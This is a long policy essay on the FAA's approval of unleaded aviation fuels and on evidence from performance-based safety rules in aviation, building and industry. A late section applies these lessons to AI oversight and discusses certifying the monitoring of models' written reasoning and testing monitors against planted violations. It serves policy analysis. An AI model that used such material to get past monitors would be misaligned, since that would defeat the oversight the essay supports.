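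Lead pollution is worst where pilots run their engines at high power just before takeoff. Levels at and near airports are usually well below the federal limit, but monitors close to some of these spots have recorded levels above it. Three studies cited by EPA found that children's blood lead was higher near airports or where piston aircraft were more active. A study of heart-related deaths among older people found higher rates near single-runway airports in years with more piston traffic, but not near larger airports.

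These studies can't easily distinguish aircraft lead from lead from other sources, such as old paint and contaminated soil. Those sources are a weaker explanation for the link with the amount of flying, since old paint, for example, doesn't shed more lead when flights increase. The harm from lead is well established, and the main uncertainty is how much of that harm aircraft cause.

In 2021 community groups petitioned EPA to act, according to *EPA Issues Endangerment Finding for Leaded Aviation Gas*, a statement by Earthjustice, the environmental law group that represented them. In October 2023 EPA found that lead from aircraft engines contributes to air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. The finding required EPA to propose emission standards for the engines, and the FAA (2023) acknowledged that the agency must now regulate the fuel's composition. The finding did not itself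 ban or restrict leaded fuel, as EPA (2023) stressed when announcing it.

### What a different rule could have changed

Rules could have affected how many engines depended on lead, though no style of rule could have produced a chemical that did lead's job without its drawbacks. For example, if the FAA had required new engine designs to run on unleaded fuel from 1990, manufacturers could have lowered the compression or chosen diesel engines. The benefit would have come slowly because few new aircraft enter the fleet, but it would have lasted, since some aircraft built in the 1990s will probably still be flying in the 2040s.

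A performance-based approach would have helped most with certification. Approvals could have stated the fuel properties each engine needed, such as a level of knock resistance and compatibility with its seals, instead of citing a specification that required lead. Any fuel with those properties would then have been legal. Someone would still have had to find out which properties mattered, but that would have been easier while more of the manufacturers were in business and still had their records.

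However, easier approval would not have been enough. In 2011 ASTM added the fuel 100VLL to D910. Its maximum lead content was about 20% lower than that of 100LL. The FAA confirmed that every aircraft using 100LL could use 100VLL, so owners needed no new approval. Samples of ordinary 100LL contained 0.47 grams of lead per litre on average, only slightly above the new maximum of 0.45. Even so, nobody was selling the new grade a decade later. The National Academies were not certain why, but suggested that refiners had little reason to pay for better ingredients and tighter quality control.

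Unleaded 94-octane fuel had a similar problem. In 2016 the FAA confirmed that aircraft approved for 80 or 91 octane could safely use it. Yet only 36 American airports offered it by early 2025, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). At airports that also sold leaded fuel, the unleaded fuel cost an average of 68 cents more per gallon in July 2024.

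Liability also helped keep leaded fuel in use, and a performance-based rule would not have removed that problem and might have made it worse. A 1994 law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits over accidents in aircraft more than 18 years old. The 2012 committee worried that a manufacturer that approved a new fuel for an old design could face new claims, including from owners whose aircraft lost value. The companies with the best technical data therefore had a reason not to take part, and that reason would have been stronger without a recognised specification to cite in court. Legal protection, or having the FAA make the approval finding itself, would have addressed the problem more directly.

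The age and ownership of the fleet also created a conflict over who should pay. Owners would bear the cost of modifying their aircraft, while much of the benefit would go to people living near airports. Subsidies could have reduced the owners' share of the cost, and so could a single approval covering many models, because each owner would not have to buy a separate certificate.

A different kind of performance-based rule, one that limited lead emissions instead of specifying what an engine needs from its fuel, could have given refiners and manufacturers a stronger incentive to invest in alternatives to leaded fuel. The FAA's airworthiness rules protected people from engine failure but set no limit on the lead that engines released, so they did not reward companies for making cleaner fuel. EPA could have set a limit that fell to zero by a fixed date and let companies choose between new fuels,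 modified engines and other kinds of propulsion.

If such a limit had taken effect before a suitable fuel was available, it could have grounded aircraft that remote communities in Alaska rely on for food and medicine, or tempted owners to use fuel that their engines couldn't safely burn. A sensible limit would have applied first to new designs, then to aircraft that could already use 94-octane fuel, and to the most demanding engines only after tests had shown that a replacement worked.

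## Approving an unleaded replacement by two routes

A company that wants to sell an unleaded replacement for 100LL can get the FAA's permission in two ways. It can apply for a supplemental type certificate, the ordinary approval for a change to a certified design, or it can enter the fuel in a government test programme that leads to fleet authorization, a process Congress ordered the FAA to create in 2018. In September 2022 the maker of G100UL completed the first route, with certificates covering every spark-ignition piston engine in the FAA's database and nearly every airplane. By summer 2026 pilots could buy G100UL at four airports.

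### What each route requires

An applicant for a certificate has to show that each engine and aircraft on its list still meets the airworthiness rules when burning the new fuel. This requirement is performance-based. The FAA explains in its July 2026 transition plan that the applicant chooses or devises its own means of compliance, and that the fuel doesn't have to perform as well as 100LL. A fuel that slightly lengthened an airplane's takeoff run could pass if the airplane still met the rules and its manual gave the right distance.

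The FAA's review covers only the aircraft. It doesn't extend to the trucks, hoses and storage tanks that carry the fuel to the airport.

For fleet authorization, the FAA runs the tests itself, through the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative (PAFI). It tests engines for detonation and wear, flies aircraft on the fuel, and soaks materials from aircraft and the distribution system in it. It then publishes a list of the engines and aircraft that can safely use the fuel.

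| | Supplemental type certificate | Fleet authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the testing | The fuel developer | The FAA, advised by manufacturers and fuel companies |
| Pumps, hoses and storage tanks | Outside the review | Part of the tests |
| Fuel specification | An ASTM standard, or the developer's own if the FAA finds it equivalent | An ASTM production standard |
| Test data | Belong to the developer | Support the ASTM standard and a summary for aircraft owners |
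| What the owner needs | A certificate bought from the developer | No certificate |

Either way, nearly every owner has to update the placard, flight manual and logbook, and some may also have to modify the engine.

The certificate route suits a small company with an unusual idea because the company needs to persuade only the FAA. But airports, insurers and engine makers have their own questions, and the developer doesn't have to share the data that might help answer them.

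### Three fuels, and the ones that dropped out

General Aviation Modifications Inc. (GAMI), a small Oklahoma company, spent 13 years developing G100UL, according to AVweb's *GAMI Unleaded Avgas Approved For GA Piston Fleet (Updated)*. The fuel received its first engine certificate in July 2021. Flying's *G100UL Avgas Replacement Set to Soon Hit Pumps* dates the approval for the whole airplane fleet to 1 September 2022. GAMI is still working on approval for helicopters.

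Swift Fuels has sought approval for its unleaded fuel, 100R, in stages. In September 2024, 100R received a certificate for one Lycoming engine and two versions of the Cessna 172. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA extended the approval to more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes in July 2026. The FAA notes that these approvals cover aircraft that could already use 94-octane unleaded fuel. The powerful engines that burn most of the lead are not yet approved. European and British authorities have accepted some of the approvals, according to Aviation Week's *Swift 100R Unleaded Avgas Approvals Grow In Europe*.

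The chemical company LyondellBasell and the racing-fuel maker VP Racing chose fleet authorization for their fuel, UL100, also called UL100E. In a joint statement, *ASTM standard specification granted for UL100E unleaded aviation gasoline* (2025), they said they expected testing to finish by September 2026. In its July plan, the FAA gave autumn as the completion date.

| Fuel | Route | ASTM specification | Status in summer 2026 |
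|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL | Certificate | None, but GAMI was seeking one | Approved for nearly all airplanes |
| 100R | Certificate, and PAFI since 15 July 2026 | Production standard since September 2025 | Approved for less demanding aircraft; fleet authorization expected in 2027 |
| UL100 | PAFI | Test standard since late 2025 | In full-scale testing; fleet authorization expected in spring 2027 |

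Several earlier candidates left the federal programme without an approval. Fuels from Shell and Swift reached full-scale testing in 2016, but Swift suspended its entry in 2018 and the FAA never authorized Shell's. Afton Chemical and Phillips 66 later entered a fuel with a manganese additive, but that fuel also dropped out. UL100 was the only fuel left in the programme when ASTM published the test standard for it, according to AVweb's *PAFI UL100E Testing Targets 2026 Completion*.

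Twelve years after testing began, PAFI had authorized no fuels, while GAMI had won approval for G100UL in almost every airplane. The certificate route was clearly the better way to get approval, but PAFI was also trying to answer questions that later kept G100UL out of most airports.

### Why so few airports sell G100UL

A fuel shortage explains only the early delay. The energy trader Vitol began making G100UL in Louisiana in April 2024, about 19 months after the fleetwide approval, and has produced more than a million gallons. That would meet national demand for only two days, but it is far more than four airports need. Vitol told a California court that it could supply any airport fuel seller or distributor in the state.

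The missing ASTM specification was a bigger obstacle. Refiners, distributors and airports rely on ASTM standards to control quality and judge risk, and the FAA reports that many large producers want a standard or manufacturers' approval before they commit to a fuel. Some local governments also cite ASTM standards in their rules. San Mateo County, for example, requires sellers to meet the standards for jet fuel, 100LL and a lower-octane unleaded grade, none of which covers G100UL.

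Manufacturers' objections matter because an owner may lose warranty cover by using a fuel the manufacturer hasn't approved. The Alameda County Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025) records that Piper, Lycoming, Continental and Textron had not approved G100UL. Piper said it could not judge the fuel without an ASTM standard and technical information from GAMI. Piper and the manufacturers' trade association gave evidence that GAMI had declined to release that information. Cirrus evaluated the fuel itself and advised against using it.

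Liability gives airport sellers another reason to wait. The FAA found that most of their insurance covers the cost of the fuel but not the consequences of an accident the fuel causes. A columnist for General Aviation News argued in March 2026 that none of the three developers has "deep pockets", so an injured passenger would have good reason to sue the airport seller or the engine maker as well.

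100LL also benefits from the new fuels' incompatibility with one another. Pilots can mix any of the three with 100LL, at least in aircraft for which the FAA has approved the new fuel, but no developer supports mixing its fuel with another unleaded one. A pilot with 100R on board could therefore land at an airport that sells only G100UL and have no approved way to refuel. Because 100LL can be mixed with each of the others, it is the natural choice for an airport with one gasoline tank.

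Price probably matters less. Vitol described G100UL as slightly more expensive than 100LL. *Full-Service 100LL Average Reaches $7.69* (Ryan, 2026) gives the average full-service price of 100LL in September 2026 as $7.69 a gallon. At a premium of 50 cents a gallon, an owner who burned 1,500 gallons a year would pay $750 more annually. That is enough to annoy an owner who gets no direct benefit from removing lead, but it is much less than the cost of damage to a fuel tank.

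GAMI's supporters think the industry created many of these obstacles itself. Aviation Consumer's *High Octane Unleaded AvGas* accuses EAGLE, the FAA-industry partnership that coordinates the transition, of openly discriminating against the certificate route. In *The Last Leaded Fuel, Part 2*, the pilot Papaefstathiou (2026) argues that the obstacle is institutions that each protected their own short-term interests, not chemistry.

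They have a point about incentives, because the legal risk of approving a new fuel for an old design still discourages manufacturers. GAMI also had a reason to avoid ASTM, since GAMI's rivals could take part in the review. But because GAMI kept its data private, manufacturers had little to examine besides the FAA's conclusion, and an engineer who has to sign an approval can reasonably want more. The reports of damage made the lack of shared data harder to overlook.

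### Reports of damage

The best-known engine problem involved UL94, the 94-octane unleaded fuel, rather than one of the three 100-octane fuels. In October 2023 the University of North Dakota reported that exhaust valve seats were wearing away in the Lycoming engines of its training airplanes. If a seat wears too far, the valve that closes against it no longer closes properly and the engine loses compression. Lycoming reported in April 2024 that UL94 may contribute to the wear under certain conditions, but that the fuel's composition and the way the engine burns it interact in complicated ways. Its investigation didn't settle on a single cause.

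The complaints about G100UL concern paint, seals and tanks. In June 2024 Cirrus warned that the fuel could degrade the sealant that keeps its planes' wing tanks from leaking. That December a California mechanic reported that G100UL damaged paint in some circumstances and that new nitrile O-rings swelled beyond their limits after five or six days in the fuel. Other pilots told the court about leaks, stains and bubbling paint.

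GAMI denies that its fuel caused the problems pilots described. Its co-founder George Braly said a ten-day simulation of a slow leak caused no paint damage, according to General Aviation News. GAMI recommends replacing nitrile parts with silicone or fluoropolymer ones, which suggests that some older seals need attention. The FAA noted that surface preparation, as well as the fuel's chemistry, could play a role in the tank sealant problems. Neither Cirrus nor GAMI had established a root cause.

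In the most useful trial, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) flew a twin-engine 1966 Beechcraft Baron for 200 hours with G100UL feeding one engine and 100LL the other. AOPA's *California judge appears reluctant to force unleaded fuel* reported that both sides developed small leaks, with more on the G100UL side, but that investigators could not conclusively determine why. Using one airplane controls for weather and flying habits, but not for the prior condition of each wing's tanks, which could well have differed after nearly 60 years.

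These reports justify caution, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted how many airplanes used G100UL without trouble. Old airplanes also leak on 100LL. Aviation Consumer raised a similar concern about 100R, citing data suggesting that one of its ingredients, ETBE, could damage rubber parts. The FAA asked for more reports in March 2025 and is now testing up to three new fuels and 100LL under the same conditions, including half-and-half blends. A larger version of AOPA's trial would also help, with the fuels assigned to the left or right wing at random and inspectors who don't know which wing holds which fuel.

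### The duty to keep leaded fuel

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 set a goal of eliminating leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or 2032 in Alaska. Under the Act, an airport that has taken federal grants and sold leaded 100LL fuel at any time in 2022 may not restrict that fuel before the end of 2030, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. This protection ends earlier if the airport or one of its fuel sellers offers an unleaded fuel that the FAA has authorized for nearly all piston aircraft and engine models. The unleaded fuel must also meet an industry consensus standard or another standard the FAA considers suitable.

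This protects pilots who would otherwise land somewhere with no fuel they can use. It also stops a local government from forcing the change, even where residents want it. In March 2025 the FAA found that Santa Clara County had unlawfully prohibited leaded fuel sales at its two airports, according to *The Rush to Discontinue the Use of Leaded Aviation Fuel*.

The Center for Environmental Health, an environmental group, tried to speed up the change through the courts. In 2014 it had settled a lawsuit against California fuel sellers and distributors, who agreed to sell the approved fuel with the least lead once it became "commercially available". In January 2025 the group asked the court to enforce that promise for G100UL. Its *Reply Brief on behalf of CEH* (2025) argued that the defendants had conceded that the fuel was both approved by the FAA and commercially available in California.

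According to AVweb's *California Fuel Distributors File Unleaded Fuel Court Defense*, the sellers replied that the fuel lacked an industry standard, voided warranties and would not work in much of the fleet. The manufacturers' association put the excluded share at 17% of general aviation aircraft, counting helicopters, experimental aircraft and light-sport aircraft, while GAMI put it below 3%. GAMI was right to leave out most experimental aircraft, since their owners can choose their fuel, but the excluded helicopters include some used by police and emergency services.

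Judge Somnath Raj Chatterjee rejected the motion on 30 May 2025. He held that G100UL was not commercially available, partly because it had no ASTM specification (Wood, 2025, *Court claims GA still doesn't have a commercially available unleaded avgas*). AVweb's *Judge Denies G100UL Motion* reported that the fuel would need to suit all gasoline-powered aircraft and have "general consensus" behind it. The Air Current read the ruling as a strong endorsement of consensus standards over private specifications.

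Under the ruling, a fuel counts as available only after the industry accepts it, so companies that promised to sell it can delay their own obligation by not accepting it. But many of the airports in the case have only one gasoline tank, and forcing them to fill it with G100UL would have left some aircraft without fuel. A narrower order could have covered only airports with a spare tank. California has since banned the sale of leaded aviation gasoline from 1 January 2031.

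### The 2026 transition plan

On 30 July 2026 the FAA published its plan for meeting the federal deadlines. The agency intends to finish the approvals and comparison tests in 2027, let the market gain experience until mid-to-late 2028, then move the country except Alaska to unleaded fuel by the end of 2030. Alaska gets two more years, partly because many places there receive fuel only once a year.

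The schedule is tight. About 3,200 airports sell 100LL, while only 212 offer any unleaded grade, according to AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*. Producers may need more than two years to reach full production of a new fuel. The supply system outside Alaska holds nine to 18 months' worth of 100LL at any time. To use that up by the end of 2030, refiners would have to start winding down deliveries between mid-2029 and spring 2030. Yet the FAA doesn't expect to begin writing the rule that ends leaded fuel until after the first round of tests. AOPA reports that the agency's outgoing deputy administrator suggested the transition could run past 2030.

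Ryan (2026) points out in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the plan also does not specify how many airports must sell unleaded fuel before 100LL can disappear. The FAA has promised a second version in late 2027, once it knows whether the fuels can be mixed and what modifications they require. Waiting for that information is sensible, but it leaves about three years for most of the work.

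Offering unleaded fuel won't be enough to end the use of leaded fuel while both are on sale. At one Colorado airport, unleaded UL94 made up about 21% of aviation gasoline sales over a year, according to the National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Montgomery-Gibbs airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering unleaded. The FAA accepts that only federal regulation will end the use of leaded 100LL.

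That regulation could also narrow the certificate route. The FAA is considering a rule that would recognise only fuels with an industry consensus standard, although the 2024 Act would let it accept others. A developer could then meet every airworthiness requirement with its own specification and still be unable to sell its fuel legally. GAMI has decided to seek an ASTM standard, which would protect it from that outcome if the committee agrees.

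### What could become as hard to replace in AI

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can move every customer to a new version overnight, and usually wants to. Nobody has to fit a placard or build a second fuel tank. Individual models are therefore unlikely to last as long as a 1966 Baron, but the tests, habits and products built around them could last much longer.

Suppose a regulator accepts a set of 500 questions as its test for dangerous knowledge of biology. After three years, the regulator has scores for 40 models, and insurers use them to set premiums. Someone then develops a better test, in which the model works for several days as an agent with laboratory software. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and some approved models would fail the new test. Every developer would prefer to keep the old test. The octane test, designed for leaded fuel, caused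 a similar problem. The regulator could make the change easier by running both tests on the same models for a year, much as the FAA is now testing the fuels side by side.

A certificate could also lock in a method of monitoring. If it required developers to monitor a model's written reasoning, a model that reasoned without words could not be certified, just as unleaded fuel can't meet a specification that requires lead. Some lock-in might be good here, because readable reasoning is a protection that a developer might give up to make a model faster, whereas lead was a hazard that people wanted to remove. A regulator could require a monitor to catch 95% of deliberately planted violations, and let a developer drop written reasoning only after another method had met that standard.

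Released weights are the closest match to the old aircraft fleet, because people can go on using them for decades. A government can end the use of leaded fuel by stopping sales, since piston aircraft need a constant supply. Released weights are harder to retire in this respect, because someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer. A safer successor would attract most users, but people who wanted the old model for its weak safeguards would keep it.

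Customers can also become attached to a model that its developer wants to retire. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, user complaints led it to restore the old model for paying customers within days. A hospital would have a stronger reason to object. If it needed four months to check that a new model summarised medical records safely, and the developer retired each model after a year, the hospital would spend a third of each year rechecking. It would reasonably ask to keep the old version, even though that would mean keeping any weaknesses found since. Common software interfaces make it easier to connect a different model, but they don't show that the new one behaves the same way.

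The comparison fails most clearly on speed. Slow approval of unleaded fuel prolonged a known harm, and the replacement was meant to do the same job without one hazard. A new frontier model usually does more than the old one and may bring new dangers. A certifier that took 13 months to examine the model might finish after its successor had gone on sale. Making replacement as easy as possible is therefore a good aim for fuel but a poor one for AI models, though it suits security fixes and better tests much more than jumps in capability.

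The G100UL case is still useful for approving new AI safety methods. A regulator might approve a new monitoring system, but hospitals and insurers might refuse it because the evidence was private. The regulator could prevent some of these refusals by making shared evidence a condition of approval. GAMI could have published how paint, seals and tank sealants held up in its fuel without revealing the recipe. Similarly, an AI developer could publish how often its monitor missed planted violations without explaining how to evade it.

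## Evidence on safety

A rule that makes approval easier can still make people less safe, so evidence for performance-based certification should cover accidents as well as approvals. Small airplanes should be a useful source of accident evidence, because the United States has counted their crashes for decades and switched from prescriptive to performance-based certification rules for them on a known date.

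### Accident rates before and after the Part 23 rewrite

American general aviation, roughly all civilian flying except airline and charter flights, has become safer since the new Part 23 took effect in August 2017. The FAA's *2025 General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 0.83 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2017 and an estimated 0.68 in fiscal 2024, the lowest rate since the agency began tracking it in 2009. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's part-year estimates are lower still. Its *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2025* (2025) put the rate for fiscal 2025 at 0.60 as of mid-August, and General Aviation News' *GA Fatal Accident Rate Down* (2026) reported 0.44 for fiscal 2026 as of early May.

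Deaths in private aviation accidents began falling long before the rule, from 631 in 1997 to 386 in 2016 (Insurance Journal, 2017). The fatal accident rate fell from 1.098 in 2015 to 0.989 in 2016, according to National Transportation Safety Board figures reported by AIN (2017).

Much of the recent improvement in the fatal accident rate also comes from a rise in estimated flight hours. Between fiscal 2017 and 2024, fatal accidents fell by only about 7%, from 209 to 195, but the rate fell by 18% because estimated hours rose by about 14%. The FAA gets those hours from a survey of aircraft owners, so an error in the survey changes the rate even if flying is no safer. General Aviation News' *GA accidents down, but fewer flying hours nudge accident rate up* (2021) reports that in 2019 the overall accident rate rose to 4.88 per 100,000 hours, even though accidents decreased, because people flew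 less.

The table combines the FAA's fatal accident rates with a separate series from AOPA, the pilots' association, as reported by General Aviation News and in AVweb's *AOPA's Annual Safety Report Shows Rise In Accidents, Decline In Fatalities*.

| Year | FAA rate (fiscal year) | AOPA rate (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2022 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

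The two rates for 2022 differ by 0.22, which is more than the FAA's rate fell from 2017 to 2024. Fiscal and calendar years overlap by nine months, so the gap probably arises because the two organisations count different flights or estimate hours differently. A gap this large would hide a modest effect of the new rule.

The rule has also had little chance to affect these rates. It applies mainly to new designs, and the FAA's *General and Business Aviation Call to Action* counts more than 275,000 general aviation aircraft. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that by July 2020 the FAA had not finished reviewing any new type certificates under the rule. In March 2025 the FAA told GAO that very few of the new aircraft were in service and that it would probably be "quite some time" before it could compare them with older designs.

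If 1,000 airplanes certified under the new rule each flew 150 hours a year, and the rule halved their fatal accident rate from 0.7 to 0.35 per 100,000 hours, they would have about five fatal accidents in ten years instead of ten or eleven. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 5% chance of five or fewer. Ten years of data would therefore be barely enough to detect a halving of the rate, and detecting a smaller improvement would take much longer.

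About 70% of accidents are pilot-related, according to AVweb, so better training or weather information could lower the accident rate without any change in design. Design still matters for these accidents because an airplane that resists stalling gives a careless pilot more room for error, which the new spin rule relies on.

Changes to existing airplanes could reveal an effect sooner. FAA officials estimated in 2020 that such changes made up more than half of the projects under the new rule. One company won approval for electronic displays that replace vacuum-driven instruments, which can fail in cloud and leave the pilot without a reference to the horizon. Researchers could compare similar airplanes with and without the new displays, after adjusting for how often each flies in bad weather. This comparison would be far more informative than the national accident rate. But GAO found that the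 FAA couldn't readily tell which modifications used the new rule, and the agency didn't show that it had fixed its tracking system until 2024.

### What the FAA expected

The FAA never expected the rewrite to change the national accident rate much. In the 2016 rule, it forecast safety benefits of $17.9 million over 20 years, mainly from airplanes that are harder to stall or spin by accident. At the time, the Transportation Department valued preventing a death at around $9.6 million, so the forecast was equivalent to saving about two lives between 2017 and 2036. General aviation accidents killed an estimated 337 people in fiscal 2024, so even if the forecast is exactly right, the effect will be too small to see in national statistics.

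The forecast assumed that accident reductions would begin five years after the rule took effect, once manufacturers had started delivering the new airplanes. Few were in service in early 2025, which suggests that even five years was optimistic.

GAO criticised the FAA in 2020 for having no way to measure whether the rule had improved safety. FAA officials replied that it would be hard to connect the rule to the accident rate. GAO agreed but pointed out that the FAA had used accident data to justify its tougher requirements on loss of control. By 2025 the FAA was tracking safety trends by type of fleet, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. This tracking lets the FAA look for an effect of the rule on safety, but it has not yet found one.

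### Light-sport, amateur-built and certified aircraft

The FAA had more accident data when it loosened the limits on light-sport aircraft in 2025. It compared light-sport aircraft with ordinary certified airplanes, which get more design oversight, and with amateur-built aircraft, which have no regulatory design requirements for materials, structure or equipment. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023), the proposal that became MOSAIC, used amateur-built aircraft as its main comparison because people fly light-sport and amateur-built aircraft in similar ways.

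According to the FAA's MOSAIC proposal, fatal accident rates since 2011 were lowest for certified airplanes, which receive the most oversight, and highest for amateur-built aircraft, which receive the least. Light-sport aircraft fell in between on both measures, which the FAA took as validation of the light-sport scheme. Aviation Today's *FAA's MOSAIC Rule Change Could Pave Way for Ultralight eVTOL Certification* (2023) reports that the agency had counted 984 light-sport accidents or incidents as of 2021, 501 of them during landing.

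In a public comment on the proposal, Meredith Holladay objected that the data were limited and that the FAA had "skewed" them to support its case. She was right that the data were limited. A survey covers relatively few light-sport aircraft, so its estimate of their flight hours is uncertain. If it overstated their hours by 25%, their true accident rate would be 25% higher than reported, which could eliminate a modest difference between their rate and that of amateur-built aircraft.

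The groups of aircraft also differ in who flies them and how. A sport pilot needs at least 20 hours of training, compared with 40 for a standard private licence, and can usually fly with a driver's licence instead of a medical certificate. Light-sport pilots therefore include both beginners and experienced pilots who no longer want to take the medical examination. Professional crews fly some certified airplanes, which lowers that group's accident rate. Amateur builders have to test their own aircraft. In *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), the National Transportation Safety Board found that these aircraft made up nearly 10% of the general aviation fleet but had about 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. Many of their accidents happened early in an aircraft's life.

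Even a perfect comparison of certified and light-sport airplanes would mostly test how much checking a design gets, rather than whether its rules are prescriptive or performance-based. Most certified airplanes now flying met the old prescriptive code, and light-sport aircraft meet detailed ASTM standards. A better study would use flight schools that operate both kinds, because the schools log their hours and similar students fly both.

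Individual accidents can reveal problems that don't show up in accident rates. In April 2009 the safety board urged the FAA to ground the Zodiac CH-601XL, sold ready-made as a light-sport aircraft and as a kit, after in-flight structural failures had killed ten people. The board suspected flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. The accepted ASTM standard was weak on flutter, and the board recommended stronger requirements to prevent it.

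The FAA announced the 2025 rule as "expanding a safe alternative to experimental amateur-built aircraft". Whether the rule makes flying safer depends partly on what buyers would otherwise have chosen. If the FAA's ranking is right, it reduces risk for buyers who would have chosen an amateur-built airplane but increases it for those who would have bought a certified one. The FAA could learn a lot by asking new owners what else they had considered.

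### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code is a more dramatic example of a performance-based rule going wrong. It replaced the country's prescriptive rules in January 1993. Builders could follow approved methods or propose an alternative, and could choose either the local council or a private certifier to approve the work.

In the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses with flat walls and no eaves became popular in New Zealand. Builders often fixed the cladding without a gap for water to drain out, and from 1995 they often used untreated timber frames. Rain got in through cracks and joints, couldn't get out and rotted the timber. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built from 1992 to 2008 had the problem. The central forecast was 42,000 homes and a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000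 each.

That figure measures the cost of repairing the damage, which is different from the cost of changing the rule. Layton converts it to NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices and notes that discounting for the years before the repairs would reduce it further. Some homes would also have leaked under the old rules, and the reform may have made other buildings cheaper. He thinks the reform could conceivably have done more good than harm. The savings would have had to be very large, but nobody can rule this out without estimating what would have happened under the old code.

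In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, the political scientist Peter May (2004) blames weak accountability more than the performance-based approach itself. The law didn't require inspections during construction. The code gave little detail on keeping water out, and the authority that approved private certifiers had not made sure they were competent. Councils wanted development, and builders could choose a lenient certifier, so approval standards fell. In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) also question the common view that the crisis shows how performance-based rules fail.

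Andrew Laxon reported in the New Zealand Herald that legislators dropped two safeguards from the original plans: a requirement for waterproofing standards and a compulsory guarantee for new houses. The official report on the crisis concluded that the guarantee would have done much to solve the accountability problem. Mosley (2025) argues that time limits on claims further weakened builders' incentives.

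May notes that similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules. This is good evidence that the disaster could have happened without performance-based rules. He also argues that a prescriptive system would very likely have caught the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver's experience supports this argument less, because leaking apartments in British Columbia caused damage estimated at around C$4 billion.

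Weak enforcement was probably the main cause in New Zealand, but the performance-based code made enforcement harder. Under the old system, builders changed their methods gradually and learned from one another's mistakes. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the New Zealand case, argues that the new code allowed larger changes while displacing the institutions that had collected this knowledge. Certifiers then had to judge how an unfamiliar wall would perform over decades. The thesis suggests treating new technologies explicitly as experiments. That could have meant building a few hundred houses with the new cladding and opening some walls after several winters before allowing thousands more.

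New Zealand kept a performance-based code after the crisis but made it more conservative. Under a 2004 law, even councils had to be accredited to approve building work. When Layton wrote, no private certifiers had qualified under the new system.

### Pipelines, food and factories

In 2018 the U.S. National Academies published *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway. The study did not find any one style of regulation to be best overall. Its final chapter, *Summary Assessment*, concluded that claims about the styles' advantages are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research on their effectiveness is lacking. Cary Coglianese, who helped define management-based regulation, highlighted the same lack of evidence in his slides on the study.

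The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that the committee classified rules by whether they specify means or ends, and by whether they address one cause of harm or the whole problem. The committee then asked which type of rule suited which problem, rather than comparing labels, which it thought was the wrong approach.

American pipeline rules use several of these types. According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, regulators require a particular electrical method of preventing corrosion because engineers understand the cause and the method works on nearly all steel pipes. To prevent bursting, the rules set a formula for the maximum safe pressure and let designers choose the steel and wall thickness. Damage from digging varies with location, so operators must write their own prevention programmes.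 They must also join a system that people call before they dig.

The size and expertise of the regulated companies also matter. Large pipeline operators tended to like management-based rules, while many small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to write their own safety programmes and preferred to be told what to do. This evidence comes from case studies, which show how each approach can work or fail but not how many accidents it prevented.

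Some studies of management-based rules have comparison groups. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), by the economist Lori Bennear, examined about 31,000 American factories after 14 states adopted management-based rules for toxic chemicals. The rules mostly required plants to plan how to use or release less of these chemicals. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants covered by the rules than at other plants, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. This is encouraging, but the plants reported their own releases, and a factory can measure chemicals far more easily than an AI developer can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

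Enforcement made a large difference in a study of California's workplace safety rule, which requires employers to have a programme for preventing injuries. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff et al., 2012) found that injuries fell by more than 20% over two years at firms that inspectors had cited for failing to train workers, correct hazards or investigate injuries. Inspectors cited those failures in only about 5% of inspections. More often, they cited a firm for lacking a written programme, and those firms showed no similar improvement. The 20% may be too high, because firms with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway, but the contrast suggests that inspectors need to check what firms do as well as whether they have a written programme.

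There is also experimental evidence that inspections reduce injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The study tested inspection rather than any style of rule, so it helps separate the effect of inspection from the effect of how rules are written.

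Safety plans and tests can fail to keep contaminated meat off the market if regulators don't act on the results. After contaminated hamburgers killed four children in 1993, the U.S. government required meat processors to identify where contamination could occur and control it. May describes repeated problems at a ConAgra beef plant from January 2001 until summer 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat. Inspectors had failed to act, so enforcement was a more obvious problem than the rules themselves.

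Performance-based rules are hard to enforce if a company can plausibly blame someone else for the result. The US government set a limit on salmonella in meat, but in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that officials couldn't shut down a beef-grinding plant for exceeding it, partly because the bacteria might already have been in the meat the plant bought. AI developers could make a similar argument when a customer modifies a model or connects it to unsafe software.

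### What is known about AI rules

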